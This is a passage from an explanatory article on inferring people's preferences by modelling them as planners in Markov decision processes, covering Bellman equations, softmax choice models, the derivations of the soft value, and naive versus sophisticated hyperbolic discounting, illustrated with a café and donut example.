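# Modelling people as planners in Markov decision processes to infer their preferences

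## What does it mean to model a person as a planner in a Markov decision process?

People's actions are evidence of what they want, but inferring wants from actions requires a theory of how wants lead to actions. One such theory describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation where the next one is made. The modeller assumes a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each action is in each situation, and uses a computer to work out what someone pursuing high utility would do. If the simulated choices match the real ones, the utility function is a candidate description of the person's preferences. If they don't, the modeller tries a different utility function or starts to question the theory.

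Economists, control engineers, machine-learning researchers and cognitive scientists use versions of this method. Their purposes range from forecasting the effects of a car tax to explaining how infants interpret moving shapes.

### The parts of the model

Suppose a person leaves home hungry. Two steps along the main street, on a corner, is a donut shop where eating has utility 5.5. A café with utility 10 is one step past the corner, three steps from home. A side street that avoids the corner also leads to the café, but takes four steps. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) used a similar but more complex map to study temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. The shortest path to a vegetarian café on their map also runs past a donut store.

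The *states* of the MDP are the situations the person can be in: at home, halfway along the main street, at the corner, at the café, at one of three points on the side street, or finished. The *actions* are what the person can do in each state. At home, they can take the main street or the side street, and at the corner, they can eat donuts or walk on. Every other state has only one action, since the person can't turn back in this example, which keeps it small. Eating ends the outing. *Transition probabilities*, written P(s′|s,a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On this map, they are all 0 or 1.

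The *utility function* U(s,a) assigns a number to each action in each state. Here U(corner, eat) = 5.5, U(café, eat) = 10, and every step of walking gets 0. Machine-learning papers call this the reward function. The last component is the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. Utility one step away counts γ times as much as utility now, utility two steps away counts γ² times as much, and so on, so γ = 1 means no discounting. Theorists usually require γ < 1 so that sums over an endless future stay finite, but γ = 1 causes no problem on a map where every walk ends in a meal.

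In a Markov model, the next state can depend only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there, so the state has to include anything from the past that matters. If eating a donut yesterday dulled the person's appetite today, the state "at the corner" would not be enough, and the modeller would need "at the corner, had a donut yesterday". *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state has to include the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. The actions specify a club and a type of shot, the transition probabilities are more spread out for difficult shots, and each shot has a cost of 1.

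The modeller chooses numbers like these. In the mazes from Baker and colleagues' experiments, a straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2 until the agent reaches its goal. Standing still also costs 1, to represent a wish to keep making progress. The café map has no cost for walking, though it could have included one.

Some authors also let utility depend on the state an action leads to, written U(s,a,s′). Averaging over the possible next states turns this into U(s,a). But as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the two versions are equivalent only under the transition probabilities used in the average. This matters only when someone wants to reuse the utility function in a different environment.

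### Policies, values and the Bellman equation

A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Main street, then walk on at the corner" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at the corner. The value of a policy in some state is the total discounted utility that the person can expect from there on by following it. Write V(s) for the value of the best policy starting from s, and Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a now and following the best policy afterwards. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties them together:

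V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) = U(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Piece by piece:

- V(s) is how good it is to be in state s, for somebody who will choose well from now on.
- maxₐ picks the best of the available actions.
- U(s,a) is what the action yields immediately.
- γ shrinks whatever comes later.
- Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) averages over the places where the action might lead.
- V(s′) is how good it will be to be there, by the same definition.

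Although V appears on both sides of the equation, on the café map we can compute it by working backwards from the end. The café is worth 10. At the corner, the person compares 5.5 from donuts with γ × 10 from walking on. The larger of these is the corner's value, which we then use to compute the value of the location one step before it.

| State | Action | U(s,a) | Q(s,a) if γ = 1 | Q(s,a) if γ = 0.5 |
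|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | eat | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Corner | eat donuts | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Corner | walk on | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Halfway | walk on | 0 | 10 | 2.75 |
| Home | main street | 0 | 10 | 1.375 |
| Home | side street | 0 | 10 | 0.625 |

Without discounting, the best policy walks straight past the donuts to the café. The two routes tie at 10, since walking is free and waiting costs nothing, so the example needs a rule that ties go to the shorter route. (A γ just below 1 would break the tie the same way, as would a small cost per step.)

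With γ = 0.5, the best policy is to stop for donuts. It changes at γ = 0.55, where 10γ equals 5.5. This threshold is the same at home and at the corner, because starting from home multiplies the values of both options by the same factor. A planner that discounts this way never changes its plan on the way. Modelling people, who do change their plans, requires a different kind of discounting.

When a person can revisit states, there is no end to work backward from. The standard method is then to guess V for every state, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain why this works in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the econometric and machine-learning work. For any γ below 1, each pass multiplies the error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on a single solution from any starting point. Convergence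 can be slow, since at γ = 0.99 it takes about 230 passes to guarantee a tenfold reduction in the error.

### The planner, and what it stands for

A *planner* is a map from utility functions U to policies π. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use this definition in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and their planner includes all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. One planner solves the Bellman equation with γ = 1 and always takes the best action. Another does the same with γ = 0.5. A third considers only immediate utility, so on the café map its policy is to eat the donuts, which give an immediate utility of 5.5 rather than 0.

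Other papers divide the model differently. Skalse and Abate use a "behavioural model" that links utility to policy. Rawat and Rust write the policy as a function of the discount factor, the utility function and the transition probabilities. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) treats the utility function as one planning parameter among several, alongside the discount factor and the agent's possibly mistaken knowledge of how the world works. The choice is mostly a matter of convention, but it is useful to know which part of the model contains γ, because a change in γ and a change in U can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a patient person who likes donuts better than the café and an impatient person who likes the café better both stop at the corner.

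A planner that always takes the best action also fails to match real people, who don't always do the same thing in the same state. Most models therefore use softmax choice, in which better actions are more probable but not certain.

The planner is a simple stand-in for a person's thinking, not a literal account of it. Modellers don't have a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate remark that such an account would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

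The person's preferences, the utility function that the modeller assumes, and the choices that the simulated planner makes are easy to confuse. The utility function is the modeller's hypothesis about the preferences, written into a program as numbers, and the simulated choices are the program's output. Only the simulated choices can be compared directly with a record of what the person did.

Suppose the person stops and eats the donuts, but the program, using utilities of 5.5 for the donuts and 10 for the café with γ = 1, chooses the café. The mismatch alone doesn't identify the error in the model. The person may like donuts more than the modeller supposed, be impatient, or never have heard of the café. Raising the donut utility from 5.5 to 11 makes the program choose the donuts, but that doesn't prove the person prefers them. Evans and colleagues give the starker example of someone who smokes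 every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

How much this matters depends on the use. Skalse and Abate observe that when the goal is to get a machine to imitate a demonstrator, the inferred utility function need not correspond to anything the demonstrator wants, so long as it helps the imitation along. When the goal is to learn what somebody is after, the correspondence is the whole point. (Whether even a well-inferred utility function deserves the name "preference" is a further question, and partly a philosophical one.)

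### Forward and inverse problems

The forward problem is to compute a policy from a given utility function and planner. The inverse problem is to find a utility function that would have led an assumed planner to produce the observed choices. Baker and colleagues call this inverse problem *inverse planning*, by analogy with vision. People often call vision "inverse graphics" because computer graphics calculates an image from a description of a scene, while seeing means recovering the scene from the image. Both inverse tasks are ill-posed, meaning that more than one answer fits the data.

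This problem arises even on the café map. Suppose an observer watches the person take the main street, pass the corner and eat at the café, and assumes an undiscounted, noiseless planner. Utilities of 5.5 for donuts and 10 for the café reproduce the walk, but so do 1 and 100. The observer can rule out 8 and 6, because the simulated planner would then stop at the corner. The observer has learned only that the café is worth at least as much to the person as the donuts.

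Control theorists were the first to study the inverse problem. Kalaba and Bellman (1963) treated a version of it in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, and a year later Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, set out to formulate the problem and, in certain cases, solve it. In econometrics, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of choices in 1987, in the tradition that economists call dynamic discrete choice (DDC). In machine learning, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the utility functions that make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Machine learning researchers still call the problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In cognitive science, Baker and colleagues proposed in 2009 that ordinary people invert a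 model of planning whenever they work out what someone else is trying to do.

Some recent work tries to make the planner more like a person. Rawat and Rust find relatively little such work in econometrics and machine learning, where much of the effort has gone into methods that handle very large numbers of states. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, model foresight as limited and varying from state to state. The planning depth they infer, roughly how far ahead a participant looks, correlates with the participant's self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity. In cognitive science, *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds the relationship between two people to the environment in which they plan. Without this addition, the models could not account for the goals and costs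 that observers infer from everyday social interactions.

### Why not just copy the policy?

To predict what a person will do, one could skip the utility function and write down the policy directly: take the main street from home, walk on at the corner, eat at the café. Machine learning researchers call this imitation learning, and economists call the analogous approach reduced-form modelling. An advantage is that one need not assume that people plan.

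Then roadworks close the main street. The copied policy still has the person taking it, and has no entry for the side street because nobody ever saw the person walk there. A planner with the old utility function and the new transition probabilities takes the side street and gets to the café. This illustrates the standard argument for inferring utilities, which is that they should carry over to situations the data don't cover. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Armstrong and Mindermann add that a utility function is preferable when somebody needs to interpret the result, and when a machine has to outperform the people it learns from, since a faithful copy includes their mistakes.

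Economists face a problem similar to the one in the roadworks example. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the tax has varied little over the years, so past behaviour gives hardly any direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. In the simulations, lowering the tax on new cars while raising the one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, bring in more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A simulation can't show by itself that the estimated preferences would still hold under a different tax. Field experiments give better evidence. Rawat and Rust cite 2006 work by Todd and Wolpin in which a model fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group changed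 its behaviour.

Infants also seem to predict movements from goals rather than from past movements. In studies that Baker and colleagues review, babies between six and twelve months old watched simple shapes move around obstacles. When the environment changed, the babies expected a shape to take the most efficient new path to the same goal rather than repeat its old motion.

One problem with this argument is that an observed policy usually fits many utility functions. Skalse and Abate prove that under the standard planners this ambiguity is harmless as long as the inferred utility function is used only in the environment it was inferred from, but that the function isn't guaranteed to work in a new one. On the café map, for example, a planner with utilities of 5.5 and 10 goes for donuts if the café shuts, but the observed walk is equally compatible with a person who can't stand donuts and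 would rather go home hungry. Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car whose utility function is inferred from city traffic. If the inference failed to separate what drivers want from how city traffic behaves, the car may drive well in town and badly in the country, as it would have if it had copied the drivers' policy.

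## How does an assumed utility function turn into choice probabilities?

If a planner always takes the best action, that action has probability 1 and every other action has probability 0. To check such a planner against a record of real choices, a modeller multiplies the probabilities of all the choices, so a single zero makes the product zero. Suppose the hungry person from the café map passes the corner on eleven days, walking on to the café on ten of them and stopping for donuts on one. If either action has a higher value than the other, the planner gives probability 0 to something the person did. This leaves only the utility functions that make the two values exactly equal, and those don't explain the ten-to-one split.

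In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied ten years of decisions by Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. If only mileage matters, the best policy is to replace every engine when it reaches a fixed mileage. But Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, a range far too wide for a single threshold.

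Rust argued that any noise in people's choices should be part of the planning problem. He considered it inconsistent to compute the optimal choice and then add a random error to it, because the theory then assumes a person solves the planning problem exactly, while the statistical model assumes the same person deviates from that solution at random.

### Softmax choice

Softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice, gets rid of the zeros. The planner takes action a in state s with probability

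π(a|s) = exp(α Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q(s,b))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The precision α sets how strongly choices follow values. At the corner, with γ = 1, stopping for donuts has a Q of 5.5 and walking on has a Q of 10. At α = 0 the person stops half the time. At α = 0.1 they stop 39% of the time, at α = 1 about 1% of the time, and at α = 10 practically never. Even then the probability of stopping is above zero, so one unexpected stop no longer rules out a utility function.

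Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another gives a handier version:

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = α [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]

The log odds of choosing one action over another are α times the difference in their values. If a person walks ten times and stops once, the best-fitting difference at α = 1 is log 10, or about 2.30. The formula also makes mistakes rarer when they lose more value, which is plausible for people. A model with a fixed error rate would not capture this.

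### Three values to put into the formula

Q depends on what the person will do later. In the Bellman equation they always choose well later, but a softmax planner doesn't, so the modeller has to decide what the planner assumes about its own future choices. Three answers are common. All of them keep the Bellman equation's formula for Q(s,a) and differ only in V, the value of arriving in a state and having to choose there:

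- The *optimal-Q planner* uses the maximum: V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a).
- The *self-consistent planner* uses the average over its own noisy choices: V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a).
- The *soft-Q planner* uses the soft value: V(s) = (1/α) log Σₐ exp(α Q(s,a)).

Ramachandran and Amir use the optimal Q in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their planner computes the optimal plan without allowing for the mistakes it will make in carrying it out. They interpret α as the modeller's confidence in the person's ability to choose high-value actions. Rust's complaint about error terms applies to this planner because the noise enters only after planning.

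Evans and colleagues use the self-consistent version. Their program has two functions that call each other. One picks actions according to their expected utility, and the other computes expected utility by simulating the actions the first would pick later. On the café map at α = 1, arriving at the corner is worth 9.95 to this planner rather than 10, because of the 1% chance of ending up with donuts. The side street is still worth 10, so the planner is very slightly more likely to take it.

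One odd effect of self-consistency is that improving a branch can lower the value of the fork. If one branch gives 2 and the other gives 0, a planner with α = 1 takes the better branch 88% of the time, so the fork is worth 1.76. If the worse branch gives 0.5 instead, the planner takes it more often, and the value of the fork falls to 1.73.

Raising the value of the good branch by 0.1 raises the value of the fork by 0.109, so when a computer solves for V by repeated guessing, its errors may not shrink from one pass to the next. When states can recur, more than one policy may satisfy the equations. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) and *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) both acknowledge this, though Cundy and Filan say it has caused them no trouble in practice. On a map where every walk ends,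 working backwards gives a single answer.

The soft value is never below the maximum, and with n actions it can exceed the maximum by up to log(n)/α. A choice can therefore be worth more than its best option. Two derivations, one from economics and one from machine learning, explain why.

Papers don't always make clear which planner they use. Giles and Chan use "Boltzmann planner" for the self-consistent version, while Cundy and Filan use "Boltzmann-rational" for the optimal-Q version and then for the self-consistent one. Skalse and Abate treat Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy policies (the soft-Q kind) as separate models with separate theorems.

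### Two examples, and what the wrong planner costs

Each planner first chooses between the fork and a sure 1.9, with α = 1 and γ = 1. Each then chooses between two doors, one leading to ten options worth 1 each and the other to a single option worth 1.

| Planner | Value of the fork (2 or 0) | Chance of taking the fork over a sure 1.9 | Chance of taking the ten-option door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal-Q | 2 | 52% | 50% |
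| Self-consistent | 1.76 | 47% | 50% |
| Soft-Q | 2.13 | 56% | 91% |

Only the self-consistent planner prefers the sure thing, because only it accounts for the chance of later taking the wrong branch. At the doors, no later choice can be wrong, because all ten options behind one of them are equally good. For the soft-Q planner, the ten-option door is worth 1 + log 10, or 3.30, and the other is worth 1.

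How much the planners disagree at the fork depends on α. All three value it at 2.00 to two decimal places when α = 5, but at 2, 1.10 and 7.98 when α = 0.1. With the doors, though, the soft-Q planner takes the ten-option door 91% of the time at every finite α above zero, because the bonus of log(10)/α shrinks at the same rate as the planner's sensitivity to differences in value grows.

A modeller who assumes the wrong planner will mistake these differences for preferences. Suppose the modeller knows what the fork offers and infers the utility of the sure thing from how often the person takes it. The error will equal the difference between the fork's value under the assumed planner and its value under the person's actual planner. If the person is a self-consistent planner with a true utility of 1.9 for the sure thing, a modeller who assumes the optimal-Q planner infers 2.14, and one who assumes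 the soft-Q planner infers 2.27.

The choice between doors leads to a larger error. A soft-Q person takes the ten-option door 91% of the time, and a modeller who assumes either of the other planners concludes that each of the ten options is worth 2.30 more than the single option. If the person instead chooses between the doors at random, like the optimal-Q and self-consistent planners, a modeller who assumes soft-Q infers a utility of −1.30 for each of the ten options, against 1 for the single option. More data would make the modeller more confident in the wrong estimate without correcting it.

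### The soft value from hidden shocks

Rust explained the variation in the bus data by proposing that Zurcher knew things about each bus that were not in the records. The soft value can be derived from this idea.

1. The utility of an action is U(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock, a temporary addition to or subtraction from its appeal. The person sees all the shocks before choosing, and the modeller sees none of them. The person maximises perfectly.

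2. New shocks arrive at every step. They don't depend on the old ones, and they have no effect on where actions lead. A person looking ahead therefore knows nothing about future shocks and has to average over them. So V(s′) is the expected value of the largest Q(s′,b) + ε(b).

3. The shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. If its mean is zero, the probability that a shock is at most x is exp(−exp(−αx − c)), where c is about 0.577. A larger α means smaller shocks.

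4. The best of several options is at most x only if all of them are, so we multiply their probabilities. The product is exp(−exp(−α(x − V) − c)), with V = (1/α) log Σ_b exp(α Q(s′,b)). This is the original Gumbel distribution shifted by V, so its mean is V, the soft value.

5. Now raise Q(s,a) slightly. The expected value of the best option goes up by the same amount in the cases where the person picks a, and doesn't change in the others. The rate at which V(s) increases with Q(s,a) is therefore the probability of choosing a. Differentiating the soft value gives exp(α Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q(s,b)), which is the softmax formula.

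If actions had no effect on later states, the future term would be the same for every action and would cancel out, leaving McFadden's model of one-off choices.

In this model, the person at the fork never makes a mistake. The chosen branch's shock averages 2.13 when they take the branch worth 0 and 0.13 when they take the branch worth 2, so their expected total is 2.13 either way, which is the fork's soft value.

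Modellers use the Gumbel distribution mostly for convenience. Rawat and Rust note that other natural candidates, such as the normal distribution, give no closed formula for the choice probabilities and take far more computation.

### The soft value from entropy

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey reached the same formula without hidden shocks. They wanted to predict a person's actions from averages in the data, such as how often the person passes the corner or how far they walk. Many policies reproduce the same averages, so they chose the most random one, meaning the one with the highest entropy, on the grounds that it assumes the least beyond the data. The entropy is "causal" because it measures the uncertainty about each action given only what the person has seen by then, not how later chance events turn out.

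The entropy of a policy in one state is H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a). It is zero if the person always does the same thing, and highest if all actions are equally likely. When Ziebart and colleagues solve their problem, each average they have to match gets a weight, and the weighted sum serves as the utility function. The solution is the policy that maximises utility plus an entropy bonus at every step, which is H/α in the notation used here.

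To see what this does in a single state, write Z for Σₐ exp(α Q(a)) and p(a) for the softmax probability exp(α Q(a))/Z. Rearranging terms gives

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) + H(π)/α = (1/α) log Z − (1/α) Σₐ π(a) log [π(a)/p(a)]

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The last sum, the relative entropy, is zero when π equals p and positive otherwise. So the best policy is softmax, and its value is (1/α) log Z, the soft value again. At the fork, the expected utility is 1.76 and the entropy is 0.37, for a total of 2.13.

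Ziebart and colleagues prove that their policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss of any policy that uses the same averages. Log-loss measures prediction error as the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. They also tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five short, imperfect demonstrations of hovering. A rival method that assumed the demonstrator was a perfect maximiser did badly, because no cost function made the demonstrations optimal.

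### One choice model with two interpretations

Rawat and Rust show that the two derivations give the same soft Q and the same choice probabilities. A DDC model and a maximum causal entropy model with the same U, γ and α therefore assign the same probability to any sequence of choices, though the methods used to search for U may differ. This means that no record of choices in the MDP can show which model explains them correctly.

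The two accounts differ on why the person chose the donuts that day. In the economist's account, the donuts were the better choice, for a reason the modeller couldn't see, and the entropy bonus is the average size of such reasons. In the entropy account, either the person likes to randomise or the randomness represents the modeller's ignorance. Rawat and Rust are sceptical that people like to randomise, since it isn't clear why anybody should care about the entropy of their own policy.

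The shock account also makes more sense of the ten-option door. If the options are ten restaurants whose appeal varies independently from day to day, the best of them on a given evening is likely to be better than a single restaurant. But the appeal of ten identical plates of food rises and falls together, so the independence assumption fails and the bonus is no longer justified.

### Precision and the scale of utility

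Doubling every utility and halving α leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because all the Q values double and the products αQ stay the same. This holds for all three planners. In the soft value, for instance, the halved α cancels the doubling inside the exponential, and the 1/α in front doubles the result. Choices therefore reveal only the product of α and U, so a careful person with mild preferences can behave exactly like a careless person with strong ones in every situation.

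Modellers deal with this in different ways. Ziebart and colleagues have no separate α, so the size of the action values determines how random the policy is. Evans and colleagues infer α along with the utilities, but they restrict each to a bounded range in advance, so any separation between the two comes from those ranges and not from the choices. A measurement in known units can also help. Rust used cost records, which put the average engine replacement at $8,062, to work out more of the cost function than he could have from the replacement decisions alone.

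As long as nothing else fixes the scale, a wrong guess for α multiplies all the inferred utilities by a common factor without changing their ranking or the predicted choices. But it makes utilities hard to compare between people. If one person's fitted utilities are twice as large as another's, that person may want things more or may just choose more consistently.

### Reasons to expect softmax behaviour

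The oldest justification is an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More* that the axiom implies each option has a positive desirability and people choose options in proportion to it. The ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options then doesn't depend on what else is available. Softmax also requires assuming that desirability is the exponential of α times value, which is a natural choice because no other smooth function leaves behaviour unchanged when every value rises by the same amount. Luce's axiom doesn't specify which Q to use, so it supports all three planners equally.

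Other justifications start from the idea that some mistakes aren't worth avoiding. Rawat and Rust describe a 2015 model by Matějka and McKay in which a person doesn't know how good the options are and first decides how much to learn about them. Acquiring information lowers the person's utility by an amount the model measures using entropy. A person who acquires the optimal amount of information then chooses with softmax probabilities. They still make mistakes, but preventing those mistakes would lower their utility more than the mistakes do. The model covers only a single choice. Rawat and Rust point out that extending it to a sequence would require the state to include the person's current beliefs about each option, which would change as the person learned.

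Cundy and Filan cite a similar result by Ortega and Braun (2013), in which a person starts with default probabilities p₀(a), and the mental effort of changing them is proportional to the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the defaults. The best policy is then proportional to p₀(a) exp(α Q(a)), which is softmax if the default probabilities are all equal.

This seems like the most believable justification for a person in a hurry, but it doesn't quite support any of the three planners. If we subtract the effort from the expected utility, a state with n actions is worth the soft value minus log(n)/α. The fork is worth 1.43, which is 1.76 in expected utility less 0.33 in effort. The ten-option door is worth exactly 1, the same as the other door. So a person who accounted for the effort of future choices would still choose by softmax at each step, but would have no special preference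 for doors with many options behind them.

### Duplicate options

On the café map with γ = 1, an optimal-Q planner takes the main street and the side street half the time each, since both are worth 10. If the modeller treats the two pavements of the main street as separate actions, the planner takes each of the three actions a third of the time. The main street's share then rises to two thirds, although neither the street nor the person has changed. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem with Luce's axiom in 1960.

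For the other two planners, duplicates also affect earlier choices. A second copy of the worthless branch lowers the value of the fork from 1.76 to 1.57 for the self-consistent planner, which is now more likely to choose a worthless branch. It raises the value from 2.13 to 2.24 for the soft-Q planner.

Softmax satisfies the "independence of irrelevant alternatives" in Luce's sense, because the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the side street and the left-hand pavement is the same whether or not the right-hand pavement is on the list. Cundy and Filan's description of softmax as violating this principle is therefore confusing. People probably do violate it, because they see the two pavements as one street.

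Bobu and colleagues tested this with an online experiment in which people chose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. Softmax over whole paths predicts that the share going left would drop to 23%, but 41% went left.

Their fix, LESS, divides the weight of each path by a measure of how many similar paths exist. The three paths on the right then count as roughly one, and the predicted share for the left stays at 47.5%. The data differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction, though the sample was so small that the true share could be well below 47.5%. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand paths over the others.

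Duplicates distort inference as well as prediction. Softmax gives a path with many near-copies a low probability under any utility function, so the modeller learns too little from a demonstration of that path, and too much from a demonstration of a path with few near-copies. Bobu and colleagues simulated some demonstrators with softmax and others with LESS, and inference was more accurate when the assumed model matched the one that had generated the paths. LESS is therefore an improvement only if people group similar options. It also requires the modeller to choose which features of the paths to compare. The method then estimates from a sample of paths how close two of them must be to count as similar.

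The costly-thinking model allows another fix, which is to set the default probabilities to one half for the left and one sixth for each path on the right. Duplicates on the right then don't lower the probability of going left, which stays at 50% if all the paths are equally good. But someone still has to decide which options to group together.

### Errors in one direction

Between two actions, softmax makes the one with the higher value more likely, whatever α is. Suppose the person would rather eat at the café, but the smell at the corner tempts them into stopping for donuts on seven days out of ten. No value of α can reproduce this while the café has the higher utility, because lowering α raises the predicted share of donut stops to half at most. With γ = 1 and α = 1, the best fit gives the donuts a utility 0.85 higher than the café's. Evans and colleagues warn that if a systematic bias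 keeps someone from choosing what they prefer, treating errors as noise may lead to the conclusion that they don't prefer it.

Rust's hidden shocks average zero and are drawn afresh at each step, an assumption that Rust admits is strong. They therefore can't represent errors that persist across steps, such as those caused by a habit or by a mistaken belief that the café has closed. To represent such errors, the modeller has to put their cause into the planner.

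## How are false beliefs, learning and inconsistent discounting built into the planner?

Evans and colleagues start from the self-consistent planner with γ = 1 and add two causes of systematic error: beliefs that may be false and a kind of discounting that makes people change their minds.

### Hyperbolic discounting

An exponential discounter never changes plans, because each step of delay multiplies utility by the same factor γ. Evans and colleagues instead use the factor 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay in steps and k sets how impatient the person is. At k = 0 there is no discounting. At k = 1, utility counts for a half after one step, a third after two and a quarter after three. Putting something off from now until the next step therefore halves its value, but putting it off from step 7 to step 8 reduces its value by only a ninth.

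In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person can have $70 in seven days or $80 in eight. With k = 1, the $70 is worth 8.75 today and the $80 is worth 8.89, so the person plans to wait for the $80. On the seventh day, the $70 is worth 70 and the $80 is worth 40, so the person takes the $70. Any discounting that isn't exponential can lead to reversals like this.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces inconsistent discounting to the economist Robert Strotz, who showed that a plan can stop being optimal tomorrow even if the person learns nothing new. David Laibson later introduced a simpler version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Immediate utility counts in full, and utility d steps away is multiplied by βγ^d, with β below 1. The mathematics is easier because only the present is exempt from β.

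### Naive and sophisticated planners

A discount curve doesn't determine a plan. Someone leaving home also has to forecast what they will do at the corner, and they may get this wrong. In the notation used here, the planner of Evans and colleagues chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(α Q_d(s,a)), where

Q_d(s,a) = U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Σₐ′ π(a′|s′,d′) Q_{d+1}(s′,a′)

Piece by piece:

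- Q_d(s,a) is the value, to the person planning now, of an action that lies d steps in the future.
- U(s,a)/(1 + kd) is the utility of that action, discounted for the delay.
- π(a′|s′,d′) is the person's forecast of what they will choose there.
- Q_{d+1}(s′,a′) is the value of that later choice. The person still judges it from the present, so the delay goes up by one.

The naive and sophisticated planners differ only in d′, the delay that the person assumes their later self will use. A naive planner sets d′ = d + 1, so it expects to weigh the options at the corner as it does at home. A sophisticated planner sets d′ = 0, because the donuts will be available immediately once the person reaches the corner. Both use d + 1 in the last term, so the sophisticated planner is just as impatient as the naive one. Both also use d = 0 when they act.

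With k = 1 and no noise, the café map gives these values:

| Where the person is | Donuts | Café by the main street | Café by the side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 5.5/3 = 1.83 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 10/5 = 2.0 |
| Halfway | 5.5/2 = 2.75 | 10/3 = 3.33 | – |
| Corner | 5.5 | 10/2 = 5 | – |

The naive planner sets out for the café by the main street, still intends to go there at the halfway point, and buys a donut at the corner. The sophisticated planner foresees this. For them the main street leads to donuts, worth 1.83, so they take the side street, worth 2.0. An undiscounted planner takes the main street and walks past the donuts to the café. One utility function thus gives three behaviours. (Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and γ = 1 gives the same three, if ties again go to the shorter route.)

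Foresight helps only if the planner has an acceptable way to avoid the temptation. If the side street took five steps instead of four, it would be worth 1.67, and the sophisticated planner would go down the main street and buy donuts like the naive one. On the original map, it also does this once k exceeds 2.25.

The detour is also more informative than the donut stop. With k = 1 and the café worth 10, a sophisticated planner takes the side street only if the donuts are worth between 5 and 6. It wouldn't be tempted by donuts worth less, and it would go for donuts worth more. A naive planner's donut stop shows only that the donuts are worth more than 5.

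Evans and colleagues also split each restaurant's utility into an immediate part and a part that arrives one step later, so the model can represent foods that people enjoy and then regret. If a donut gives 7 immediately and −2 one step later, it is still worth 1.83 from home, but at the corner it is worth 6 rather than 5.5.

Noise makes the two types harder to tell apart. At α = 5, the naive planner takes the main street 92% of the time and the sophisticated one 36%. At α = 1, where choices are noisier, the figures are 57% and 52%. The sophisticated planner then has a 38% chance of walking past the donuts by mistake, which is enough to make the main street slightly better than the detour.

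The softmax formula also makes naive planners mispredict their own choices for a reason that has little to do with temptation. Suppose meals worth 10 and 5.5 were both available immediately at the corner. When the planner is at home, discounting shrinks the difference between the meals from 4.5 to 1.5, so at α = 1 they expect to choose the worse meal 18% of the time. At the corner, they choose it 1% of the time.

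On a map where every walk ends, we can compute the sophisticated plan by working backwards from the end. In an endless task, each self's best choice depends on what later selves do, and a consistent plan is an equilibrium among them. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies whether such equilibria exist when the planner has an entropy bonus.

### The planner as a program

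Evans and colleagues wrote their planner in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. WebPPL programs can make random choices, and the language computes the probabilities of the results. The planner has two functions. `agent` picks actions, and `expUtility` computes their expected utility. `expUtility` calls `agent` with the next state and a delay to predict later actions.

In the naive version, this call passes `delay+1`. Replacing that with 0 makes the planner sophisticated. Such a change doesn't require a new inference algorithm, because the language's general-purpose inference procedures work on the program itself. A modeller can therefore try out a bias by editing a line or two, as long as the map is small. This approach takes a lot of computation, though, because the program has to evaluate the same state separately at each delay.

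### How much present bias can cost

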